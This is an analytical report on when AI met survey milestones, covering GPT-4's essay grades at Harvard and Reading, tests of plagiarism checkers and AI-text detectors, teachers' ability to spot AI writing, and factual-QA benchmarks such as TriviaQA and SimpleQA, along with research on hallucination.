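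### Harvard instructors marked GPT-4 in July 2023

Maya Bodnick had just finished her first year at Harvard when she asked seven professors and teaching assistants to grade GPT-4's answers to assignments from their own courses. The papers were up to nine pages long. She described the results in *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*, an article in the politics newsletter Slow Boring.

Bodnick told the markers that either she or the AI might have written each essay, although GPT-4 had written all of them. In an interview with the Boston broadcaster GBH (2023), she spoke of eight professors, not seven, probably because the article originally included a C for an eighth paper, from a writing course. The editor removed it in a correction because the graduate student who marked the paper did not teach that course.

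She joined several replies together because GPT-4 wrote only about 750 words at a time, but she didn't change the text. She left out citations and asked the markers to ignore their absence.

The seven papers received three As, an A-minus, a B, a B-minus and a Pass. Two of them are close to history:

- For a course on the American presidency, GPT-4 had to choose a modern president and identify his three greatest successes and three greatest failures, in six to eight pages. The teaching assistant gave it an A for doing "a very good job of hitting each requirement".
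- For a course on Latin American politics, it had to explain what had caused the region's many presidential crises, in five to seven pages. Professor Steven Levitsky gave it a B-minus.

The presidency paper is good evidence for the lenient reading. A long essay on recent political history got an A at a university, rather than a high school, from a teacher who thought a student might have written it.

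The B-minus matters just as much, because the survey's whaling question is more like the question about Latin America. Both require the writer to explain causes and effects, decide which causes matter, and defend that choice. The presidency assignment supplied most of the structure, so a writer who filled in six sensible items had done much of what a good grade required.

Four of the six papers with letter grades were in the A range. If those six were a random sample of GPT-4's college essays, a 95% confidence interval for its rate of A-range grades would run from 22% to 96%, which is too wide to be a useful estimate. Bodnick also acknowledges Harvard's grade inflation and suggests that the same work might have earned Bs and Cs at a stricter university. On the other hand, these were all college assignments, and the survey asked about high school.

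Results from Bavaria and England also suggest that GPT-4 did better than its predecessor. GPT-3.5 failed the Bavarian Abitur overall in early 2023, but nearly six months later GPT-4 earned a "solid 2" (the German grade for "good"), according to the University of Passau's *Passau study shows* (2023). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that in a blind trial with psychology exams at the University of Reading, almost 84% of GPT-4's answers were better than the students'.

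### Faults that markers found, and one they mostly couldn't

Invented sources are the best-known fault in AI-written essays. A model that answers without searching predicts a reference as it would any other text, so it can give a plausible author, title and date for a book that doesn't exist. In March 2025, Harvard Magazine's *AI Anxiety* still warned that the sources AI uses "often do not exist". Search-assisted models can take references from pages they find, which should help, though a real source may still not support the claim.

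The 2023 trials barely tested citations. Bodnick removed them from the assignment, AP essays do not require any, and Herbold and colleagues chose topics that need no sources. A history teacher who looked up every book in the bibliography might well have failed an essay that Bodnick's markers gave an A. The 2023 marks are probably too generous for homework that requires references.

The markers did notice thin argument. Levitsky objected that the paper ignored the case for presidential government, left out economic factors and relied too heavily on the charisma of individual leaders. He also thought Venezuela was a poor example. Another of Bodnick's markers gave a letter in Spanish a B, partly because it had "no analysis". On the AP rubric, such essays would probably earn the points for thesis and context but have trouble earning the second points for evidence and analysis, which separate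 middling essays from top ones.

Herbold and colleagues found that every ChatGPT essay in their collection began its last section with "In conclusion", and that nearly all opened with a general statement about the topic. The students' essays were less rigidly structured. A rigid structure may help a single essay, since markers reward a clear line of reasoning and a teacher would notice the formula only after reading several essays. GPT-4 also almost never wrote phrases such as "I think" or "it is believed". That could do more harm in history, where a good essay has to distinguish what the evidence establishes from what historians only suspect.

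Some history educators object on principle. Historisches Forum Bayern's *KI-Anwendungen im Geschichtsunterricht* (2026), guidance for history teachers in Bavaria's academic secondary schools, describes AI texts as compilations, not historical accounts in the usual sense, because the models do not generate them by criteria such as truth. This is a good reason to teach students to write history themselves, but it has little bearing on the survey's condition, since a teacher grades the essay and not how it was written. The guidance does describe the language of these texts as often convincing.

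### Two dates for the grade condition

On the lenient reading, which requires only a single A, the earliest documented date for something close to a history essay is **July 2023**, based on the A for the presidency paper. GPT-4 had been publicly available since 14 March, so it could probably have earned the same grade four months earlier. If short essays in any subject count, the date could move back to December 2022, based on the physics marks from Durham. For history, though, the first version of ChatGPT received a B or B-minus in a neighbouring subject, an F and 9 out of 15, which are too weak to support a claim of high grades.

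Under the strict reading, a model must earn top marks consistently, and GPT-4 did not do that in 2023. Levitsky gave it a B-minus, and its written answers in AP World History fell short of the standard for a high grade. Perhaps it would have done better on ordinary high-school assignments, which are easier than either. But the evidence supports no date earlier than **the second half of 2023**, which is a lower limit rather than an estimate of when a model succeeded.

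OpenAI has since replaced all of the models that earned these marks. More recent evidence is less direct. EDsmart's *AI Earned Mostly B’s and C’s in a 2021 College Study* (2026), a company press release that looks back at the GPT-3 trial, analyses more than 500,000 student enrolments and reports that A grades have risen by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and coding of the kind AI can do. Students handing in AI-written work could explain the rise, but so could students using AI to improve their own drafts, or instructors becoming more lenient. Newer models would very likely do better than GPT-4 on the whaling question. Putting a year on the strict reading would take a different test, in which several history teachers mark a large set of essays without knowing who wrote them and check the references. The testers would also have to avoid picking questions to suit the model.

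## Did the essays pass plagiarism detectors, and could graders tell?

The survey required the essay to earn high grades and "pass plagiarism detectors". In 2016, passing ordinarily meant getting past a text-matching checker, which most of ChatGPT's essays did from the start. Today many readers would think instead of AI-text detectors, the best of which catch most unedited machine-written text. GPT-4's essays also went unnoticed by graders in real university exams in 2023, though the survey did not require this.

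### Why new text gets past a text-matching checker

A text-matching checker compares an essay with a very large collection of web pages, academic articles and other documents, and reports a similarity score, the percentage of the essay that matches. It also shows the matching passages alongside their sources. A teacher has to check these for plagiarism, because properly quoted sentences match too.

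A language model picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so its wording is usually new, even for familiar ideas. Suppose that at each step it has a 70% chance of choosing the same word as some existing page on the topic. The chance of matching that page for ten words in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%, and for 20 words it is under 0.1%. Where a topic has a standard wording, the chance at each step may be more like 99%, which makes a 20-word match likely (82%). A plagiarism checker should therefore find few matches in a model's essay apart from definitions, quotations and set phrases.

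In *Will ChatGPT get you caught?*, Khalil and Er (2023) got roughly this result. They had ChatGPT write 50 essays of 500 words, each on a different topic, then ran 25 through Turnitin, a plagiarism checker many universities use, and 25 through iThenticate, a checker from the same company.

| Similarity score | Essays in iThenticate | Essays in Turnitin |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 17 | 12 |
| 10–20% | 5 | 6 |
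| 20–40% | 3 | 6 |
| Over 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average score | 8.76% | 13.72% |

Forty of the 50 essays scored under 20%, the level that Khalil and Er treated as acceptable. There is no universal pass mark, and with a limit of 10% only 29 would have passed. An essay on the laws of physics scored highest, at 64%, and contained Newton's laws in nearly their standard wording. Most of the others above 20% were on computing and statistics, where textbook definitions are also common.

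None of the topics was a typical history question. The closest, on the cultures of the Middle East and South America, scored under 10%. An essay on whaling would probably score low too, because there are few fixed definitions to repeat.

One in five of ChatGPT's essays exceeded the limit, so not all of them passed. But a student's essay that states Newton's laws correctly will also match many web pages. Khalil and Er tested no student essays for comparison, so their test can't show whether ChatGPT's scores were worse than those of students who wrote their own essays.

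In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) call this study problematic, arguing that it makes little sense to use text-matching to catch a language model, because the model chooses its words partly at random. That is a good reason for schools not to rely on these checkers, but it only explains why the essays passed and doesn't change whether they met the survey's condition.

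Khalil and Er also pasted the essays back into ChatGPT and asked whether a chatbot had written them. It answered yes for 46 of the 50, and they concluded that ChatGPT was better than the plagiarism checkers at detecting AI-written essays. But the test included no human essays, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 50 out of 50. A model can also make up an answer to such a question.

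Other tests of text-matching had similar results. Weber-Wulff and colleagues describe one by Gao's team, in which a free checker rated nearly all of 50 ChatGPT-written scientific abstracts as completely original. *ChatGPT in Research and Education* (2024) reports that Ventayen also found low Turnitin scores for ChatGPT's essays. But Weber-Wulff and colleagues noticed that Turnitin often gave ChatGPT's text high similarity scores, especially for program code, which has little bearing on history homework.

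Passing a plagiarism detector is very easy by itself. A program that strung together random dictionary words would have done it in 2016. The condition is demanding only when the essay must also earn an A, because the system then can't get the grade by copying.

### How an AI-text detector works

An AI-text detector has no source to find, so it has to judge the writing itself. Many detectors measure how predictable the text is. They run it through a language model of their own, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The usual summary of these probabilities is called perplexity:

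perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Here n is the number of words and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, the same as if each word were chosen from ten equally likely words. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. If a surprising word with a probability of 0.001 replaced the last one, the perplexity would rise to 11.2.

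Language models favour probable words, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than human writing, which is less predictable. Some detectors flag any text whose perplexity is below a chosen threshold. Developers build others by training a model on a large set of labelled human and machine-written texts until it can tell them apart.

A text-matching report points to a document that anyone can read to see whether the student copied. An AI-text detector typically gives only a label or a percentage, which leaves a teacher little to check. Weber-Wulff and colleagues worry that a student accused on this basis alone would have no possible defence.

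### The first detectors made many mistakes

Early claims for AI-text detectors did not hold up well. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) report in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* that OpenAI withdrew a detector that had identified only 26% of AI-written text. They also report that Turnitin first claimed to detect 97% of text by ChatGPT and GPT-3 while wrongly flagging fewer than one in 100 human texts. The company later acknowledged that its results in real use differed from those in its laboratory.

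Between March and May 2023, Weber-Wulff and colleagues ran the broadest independent test of that period, putting 54 documents through 14 detectors, including Turnitin's. Nine people from fields that included history prepared the documents and made sure that none of the human-written texts had ever been online. This matters because a model may have learned from any text on the web.

| Documents (nine of each kind) | Average share that the detectors classified correctly |
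|---|---|
| Written in English by a person | 94% |
| Written by a person in another language, then machine-translated | 69% |
| Written by ChatGPT, first set | 63% |
| Written by ChatGPT, second set | 70% |

The other 18 documents were ChatGPT texts that a person had edited or software had paraphrased, and the detectors did much worse on these. No detector reached 80% accuracy across all 54 documents.

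The detectors behind these averages performed very differently. Content at Scale classified every document as human, including all those by ChatGPT. GPTZero missed only one of the 18 unedited ChatGPT texts, but it also flagged nine of the 18 documents that people had written, and six of those nine were machine-translated. Turnitin flagged all 18 unedited ChatGPT texts and none of the human ones.

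Weber-Wulff and colleagues conclude that the detectors are "neither accurate nor reliable", which is fair for the group as a whole and a reasonable warning to schools. But whether an essay passes depends on which detector the school uses. Turnitin's was already widely used, and an unedited ChatGPT essay would probably not have passed it in April 2023.

Turnitin wrongly flagged none of the 18 human texts, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of such texts would still have about a one in 20 chance of the same result. The company had also approached the researchers to offer access, so it knew the documents were part of a test.

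### Which students do detectors flag by mistake?

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) found much larger errors when testing seven detectors on essays written by people. The test used 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese education forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven agreed on 18 of them.

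Liang and colleagues attribute the flags to low perplexity, which means that each next word is easy to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their writing more predictable. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the average share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

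One problem with that experiment is that ChatGPT had rewritten the essays, so flagging them was no longer entirely wrong. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate comparison. They measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the native language had significantly lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review ratings. The explanation seems right, although the two sets of school essays also differed in other ways, such as age and assignment.

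These mistakes make it harder to apply the survey's condition. If a detector flags most essays by a group of students, a flag on a GPT-4 essay hardly counts as a failure. A fair test would compare how often a detector flags the model's essays with how often it flags the students'.

### Better detectors by 2025

By January 2025 the best detectors had improved a lot. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested several on non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. They took human-written articles from eight American publications, such as the New York Times and National Geographic. For each article, they had a model write another with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The table gives the results for the three models whose text they left unaltered, with 30 articles by each model and 90 by people.

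| Detector | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | o1-pro (OpenAI) | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 90 |
| GPTZero | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 0 of 90 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 1 of 90 |
| Binoculars | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 0 of 90 |
| RADAR | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 90 |

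(Binoculars has two settings, and these figures are for the more sensitive one. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products.)

GPTZero wrongly flagged three of nine English texts by people in the 2023 test, but none of 90 this time. The texts differed between the tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

o1-pro was the newest model in the test, and it works through a problem at length before it answers. Three of the four better detectors caught noticeably fewer of its articles. This suggests that a new kind of model can get past a detector for a while, until the developers catch up. Pangram caught all 30, however, so the drop is not inevitable. As in 2023, editing lowered detection for most of the software, although Pangram held up well.

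OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much newer models, so these figures do not show how well detectors work against the models of 2026. The human-written articles also came from professional journalists rather than students, and a teenager's five-paragraph essay may look more like a model's work than a magazine feature does.

### What is a flag worth?

How far a teacher can trust a detector's flag depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of essays that came from a language model. Suppose 10% of 100,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 machine-written essays and wrongly flags 900 of the 90,000 written by students. So 900 of its 9,900 flags, or one in 11, are wrong.

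In general, if a is the share of essays that are machine-written, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of student essays that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = a × c / (a × c + (1 − a) × f)

The table changes one number at a time from the first row.

| Machine-written | Caught | Student essays wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
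|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 900 | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 50% | 90% | 1% | 45,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 5.2% | 9,000 | 4,680 | 34% |

In a school where very few students cheat, most flags are false even if the detector is very good. The 5.2% in the last row is the average error rate on American eighth-graders' essays in Liang and colleagues' test. At that rate, a third of the flags are false.

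Small tests can't show which row a school is in. Pangram's one mistake in 90 is consistent with a true error rate of well under 1% or of 6%.

At the same 1% rate, a student who hands in 100 essays over a school career would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose plain vocabulary sets off a detector once will probably set it off again. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but those students would be flagged repeatedly.

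The survey's condition depends on the 1,000 machine-written essays that the detector misses, not on how many honest students it accuses. A model whose essays pass one time in ten has not met that condition in any ordinary sense.

### Thirty-three students who didn't exist

The University of Reading in England ran an unusually realistic test of whether graders notice AI-written answers. In the summer of 2023, with the approval of senior staff, Scarfe and colleagues created 33 fake student accounts and used them to submit GPT-4's answers to real psychology exams. Students took these exams at home and could consult books and the internet, but were not allowed to use AI. The graders did not know about the experiment.

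The researchers entered 63 fake submissions across five modules, alongside 1,134 from real students. Forty-six of the fakes consisted of four short answers each, and the other 17 were single essays with a limit of 1,500 words. GPT-4's replies were too short for an essay, so the researchers joined two or three for each one. They removed the occasional reference list, which the exams didn't require, but didn't otherwise edit the text or regenerate weak answers.

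Markers flagged four of the 63 submissions (6%) as suspicious for any reason, and mentioned AI for only two. All four were short-answer papers. None of the 17 essays was flagged, even though the system for essay exams also ran a text-matching check. This is further evidence that new text generated by GPT-4 passes such a check, though Scarfe and colleagues don't give the similarity scores.

Markers had received the department's standard guidance, which included watching for answers that seemed "too good to be true" or references that didn't support the claim. Nearly all knew about the threat from ChatGPT. They had no official AI-text detector, although a few put suspicious answers through free online detectors. The result could have been very different with detection software, since Turnitin flagged every unedited ChatGPT text in the test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues that spring.

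GPT-4's submissions also got higher marks than the students', by an average of just over half a degree class, or a little more than five percentage points. Most of GPT-4's earned a First or an upper second, the two highest classes. Only 16% of student submissions got a higher mark than the median GPT-4 submission on the same module.

Scarfe and colleagues also calculated how often GPT-4 would beat an equal number of students. For each module, they drew a random group of students the same size as the GPT-4 group, compared the two medians, and repeated this 100,000 times. Overall, GPT-4 had the higher median 83.4% of the time, but it won almost every time in four of the modules and only 19% of the time in the fifth. A heise online article misreported the overall result as almost 84% of GPT-4's answers being better than the students'.

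The fifth module was a final-year essay exam with three GPT-4 submissions, which scored towards the bottom of the class. Scarfe and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 struggled with more abstract reasoning, but warn against drawing strong conclusions from three essays. In the second-year essay exam, GPT-4's 14 essays beat the students' almost every time. That exam is closer to high-school work and included more AI essays than any of the small trials on history and politics, though its subject was psychology.

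Some of the real students probably used AI too. Scarfe and colleagues think this was widespread. If so, they were partly comparing GPT-4 with itself, and the markers missed other AI-written work besides the 59 fake papers.

### Can teachers do better if they are looking for it?

In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) asked teachers to look for AI-written essays, which the markers at Reading weren't doing. The essays answered a TOEFL question about whether getting on with students matters more for a teacher than knowing the subject. Each participant read two essays by German-speaking secondary-school students and two by ChatGPT, with one strong and one weak essay from each source. To get weak essays from ChatGPT, the researchers gave it the official description of a low-scoring essay.

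In Germany, 89 trainee teachers did no better than guessing when they tried to tell ChatGPT essays from student essays. They correctly identified 45% of the ChatGPT essays and 54% of the student essays, even though they knew that half of the texts came from AI. Their average confidence was about 77%.

The second experiment involved 200 teachers who were native English speakers, mostly from Britain and North America. They knew only that some of the essays came from AI.

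| Essay | Teachers who thought a student wrote it | Teachers who thought AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, by a student | 63% | 37% |
| Strong, by ChatGPT | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Weak, by a student | 83% | 17% |
| Weak, by ChatGPT | 89% | 11% |

These teachers mostly assumed that bad writing was human, so nearly all of them took the weak ChatGPT essay for a student's. The survey's essay has to earn high grades, so the strong essays are the relevant ones. The teachers did better than chance on those, but not by enough to be useful. If models wrote 100 of every 1,000 strong essays, teachers with these error rates would suspect about 65 of those 100 and 333 of the 900 student essays, so more than four-fifths of their suspicions would be wrong.

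All 200 teachers judged the same strong ChatGPT essay, so the 64.5% applies only to that text. A typical ChatGPT essay might be easier or harder to spot. Here too, the AI essay got higher grades, by about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale when teachers took both strong essays for student work.

No More Marking's *Can teachers spot a ChatGPT essay?* points out that a teacher who knows how a student usually writes may notice a sudden change in style or standard. Neither experiment gave teachers this advantage. It seems plausible that it would make submitting an AI essay riskier for ordinary homework than in an anonymous exam. But the same essay might not raise suspicion if it came from a stronger student, because the teacher would be comparing it with that student's usual work.

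### Readers who know what to look for

Some people are far better at spotting AI writing than the average teacher. Russell and colleagues had freelance readers judge the same kind of articles used to test the detectors. Four readers who never used language models for writing caught 57% of GPT-4o's articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five others, who regularly used language models for writing tasks such as editing, caught 93% and wrongly flagged few human articles, without any training or feedback.

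Russell and colleagues then took the majority vote of these five on each of 300 articles, including some the researchers had altered to make them harder to detect, and the vote was wrong on one article.

Majority voting explains much of this. If each of five readers misses 7% of machine-written texts, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will miss only about 0.3%. But a student's essay normally has one reader, and individual readers were much less consistent. One caught at least 26 of 30 articles by GPT-4o and all 30 by Claude, but only five of 30 by o1-pro, because that reader relied too heavily on informal writing as a sign of a human author.

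The readers' explanations suggest that the skill can be learned. They noticed words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Readers without this experience tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone. By 2026 many teachers have presumably read a lot of machine-written text, so they may be better at spotting it than teachers were in 2023. But newer models may have fewer of these habits, which would make their text harder to spot.

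### Was the condition met?

The essays passed text-matching plagiarism checkers. The direct evidence dates from early 2023, but GPT-3 chose its words in much the same way, so its essays would very likely have passed in 2020. Requiring essays to pass these checkers doesn't push back the dates for high grades, because models could already write original text by the time they could earn those grades.

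Whether AI-written text passed AI-text detectors depended on the detector. In 2023, ChatGPT's unedited text could pass the weaker ones but not Turnitin's, and in January 2025 Pangram flagged every unaltered article from three newer models. If an essay has to pass the best detector available, there is no evidence that an ordinary chatbot's unedited work had done so by then.

The task may still have been feasible, since the survey asked what a leading lab could do within a year if it tried. Labs train chatbots to be helpful and clear, which gives their writing a recognisable style. A lab that set out to imitate student writing might well have succeeded. Scarfe and colleagues cite an argument that, for a sufficiently advanced model, even the best detector can do only slightly better than chance. The argument holds if a model's writing becomes statistically almost identical to people's. Russell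 and colleagues' results suggest that commercial models were still a long way from that in 2025.

GPT-4 met the condition for human graders in the summer of 2023, when graders at Reading failed to detect any of its 17 essays. A panel of experienced readers would probably have caught most of them, but schools don't use such panels to grade homework.

It makes most sense to judge an essay by the detectors in use when the student hands it in. A pass in 2023 then remains a pass even if detectors later improve. If the latest detectors counted instead, a model could meet the milestone in March and no longer meet it in June, after a developer updates its detector.

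Text-matching could work again if AI companies kept a searchable record of everything their models wrote, so that a checker could compare an essay against it. Companies could also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can detect. A student could avoid both methods by using a model from a company that does neither.

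## When did AI answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access?

By September 2025, language models that searched the web could answer short factual questions about as accurately as a careful person with a browser. The 2016 panel had forecast a 50% chance of reaching the survey's milestone by a date between 2021 and 2026, depending on how the question was framed. Taken literally, the survey's wording requires a system to do better than an expert on every such question, which no system does or is likely to do.

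### Why the usual tests are only a partial match

The factoid task compares AI with an expert who can search the internet, but people who build question-answering tests usually want an inexpensive, repeatable way to compare models with each other.

Many of the best-known tests are closed-book, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't satisfy the survey's wording.

Test designers also prefer hard questions, since a test on which every model scores 98% can't rank them, but the survey is about easy questions. A model that gets 50% on a deliberately hard set may correctly answer nearly all the questions people commonly type into Google. Most tests also don't include a human for comparison, and those that do rarely use an expert.

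### GPT-3's memory for trivia

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives closed-book scores on two sets of fairly simple questions.

The first set, *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), contains about 96,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. A typical question is "What is solid CO2 commonly called?" (dry ice). The second set, Natural Questions, comes from the Google search engine. According to *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022), the answers are in Wikipedia pages among the top five search results. These questions are therefore "easily Googleable" almost by definition.

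Testers usually mark the answers by exact match. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) describes a version for TriviaQA in which a program cuts the reply at the first comma, full stop or line break, puts it in lower case, removes articles and punctuation, and checks whether the rest is identical to the listed answer. If the listed answer is "dry ice", the reply "It is commonly called dry ice" is marked wrong. Showing the model some sample questions and answers first helps it reply in the right form.

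| System | Source of its answers | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | Memory | 64.3% | 14.6% |
| GPT-3, one example | Memory | 68.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-3, 64 examples | Memory | 71.2% | 29.9% |
| T5-11B+SSM, trained for the test | Memory | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| RAG, trained for the test | An index of 21 million documents | 68.0% | 44.5% |

GPT-3 answered from memory, while RAG looked things up. GPT-3 scored higher than RAG on TriviaQA but much lower on Natural Questions. The second result matters more here because Natural Questions consists of real Google queries, which are closer to what the survey described. GPT-3's 30% there was far below what an expert with a browser would get.

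Both GPT-3 scores are somewhat unreliable. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raises the possibility that GPT-3 had seen most of the TriviaQA test questions and their answers during training, which would have inflated its scores. This is plausible for questions copied from public quiz sites. Exact-match marking, on the other hand, can lower scores. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, notes that Gopher lost points for many correct answers because it tended to add extra information. GPT-3 may have lost some points the same way, especially when it had no examples to follow.

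The human score on TriviaQA doesn't measure how well an expert with internet access could do. Joshi and colleagues had a person answer questions from a fixed set of documents and skip any question that the documents didn't settle. With Wikipedia articles, the person got 79.6% of the questions right, and the articles contained the answer to 79.7%, so the person was right almost every time the answer was there. With a search engine, the same person would presumably have scored far higher.

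### Questions chosen to defeat GPT-4

ChatGPT and GPT-4 became known for inventing facts as well as references, believable falsehoods that researchers call hallucinations. TriviaQA and Natural Questions had also become too easy to show differences between the leading models, so OpenAI built a harder test, SimpleQA.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how its 4,326 questions came about. A trainer (a person OpenAI used to write and check data) wrote a question with one indisputable answer and linked to a web page that supported it. The trainer then read four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and dropped the question unless at least one reply was wrong. A second trainer answered independently, and the question survived only if the two answers matched. One survivor asks which American TV station first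 showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. (It was KVOS-TV.)

| Model, without search | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o answered three in five questions wrong and almost never declined to answer. This error rate doesn't carry over to ordinary questions, because the trainers had discarded every question that all four replies got right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't used to select the questions, also did badly, so they do seem hard for models in general.

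The set had faults too. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, along with some wrong reference answers. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and accepted a range of values for many numerical answers. The change in marking alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

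On the final version, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without search, compared with 50.9% for GPT-5 and 34.4% for GPT-4o. Scores without search have kept rising. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, listed 74.0% for ERNIE 5.0 and 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. These models almost certainly answered without search, since the page lists 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to the score that Haas and colleagues measured without search.

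### Why would a model make up a birthday?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers explain this behaviour in two parts, one for each stage of training.

The first stage is the training on a huge collection of text, where some facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a person's name helps anyone work out their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can't distinguish the true one from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound by comparing two tasks: writing a valid statement, and classifying a given statement as valid or not. For the classification task, half of the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model classifies a statement as valid if the probability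 it gives to that statement is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in classifying) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how far off the model's probabilities are overall, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training.

A model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Here V is 1, E is 364 and δ is zero. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the model classifies every date as invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, but valid statements make up half of the classification test, so its error rate on that test is 50%. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, for the model's guesses. A random guess would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is consistent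 with this bound.

The same reasoning applies to facts that rarely appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This explains invented facts better than it explains mistakes copied from the training text. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. The theory they build on, by Kalai and Vempala, doesn't define truth separately from the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, in that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. A model that repeated Wikipedia's outdated count of lizard species would be wrong without hallucinating.

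The second part of the explanation concerns marking. After the first stage, developers refine a model and compare versions using tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only help. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs p points, an option that Wei and colleagues discuss. A model that is right with probability c then expects to gain

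c − (1 − c) × p

from answering, which is positive only if c is greater than p/(1 + p). With no penalty it should always guess. With a penalty of one point it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with nine points, only if it is more than 90% sure.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. In the tests by Haas and colleagues, GPT-4o got 34.4% of questions right and 62.6% wrong, while Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% right and 16.3% wrong and declined to answer the rest. GPT-4o has the higher accuracy. But if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-4o would score −28.2 per 100 questions and Claude Opus 4 would score +2.9.

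Kalai and colleagues think the remedy is to change how the main tests mark uncertain answers. That would probably help, but developers can reduce hallucinations without it. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists OpenAI's o4-mini with 24% accuracy and a 75% hallucination rate. It lists a later small model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, with similar accuracy (22%) but about a third of the hallucination rate (26%).

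Declining to answer makes a model more trustworthy, but it doesn't meet the survey's standard of answering better than an expert with internet access, who would look the answer up.

### What changes when the model can search?

A search-assisted model writes a query, reads the results, and either answers or searches again. This removes much of the difficulty with rare facts. A date that appears on one web page is hard to memorise from billions of pages of training data, but it may appear in the first result for a well-chosen query.

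OpenAI had tried this approach in 2021 with a research system called WebGPT. The approach reached the public in 2023, when Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine and OpenAI added web browsing to ChatGPT.

Haas and colleagues report that models allowed to use tools such as search get a "near perfect" score on SimpleQA Verified, though they give no figure. When editing the benchmark, they used search-assisted models to look for conflicting sources, and removed numerical questions if the sources, including those models' answers, disagreed by more than 5%. This is a sensible way to find bad questions, but it raised the score a little by also removing some that a searching model would have got wrong.

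Two listings for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest how much searching raises scores. LLM Stats, another site that collects results, gives DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 97.1% on SimpleQA, the highest score of 44 models. Wizwand lists a closely related model, DeepSeek V3.2-Thinking, at 28.0%. Memory can't plausibly explain a 69-point gap between such similar models, so the higher score very likely comes from a test with search turned on. That score is self-reported, like all the SimpleQA results on LLM Stats.

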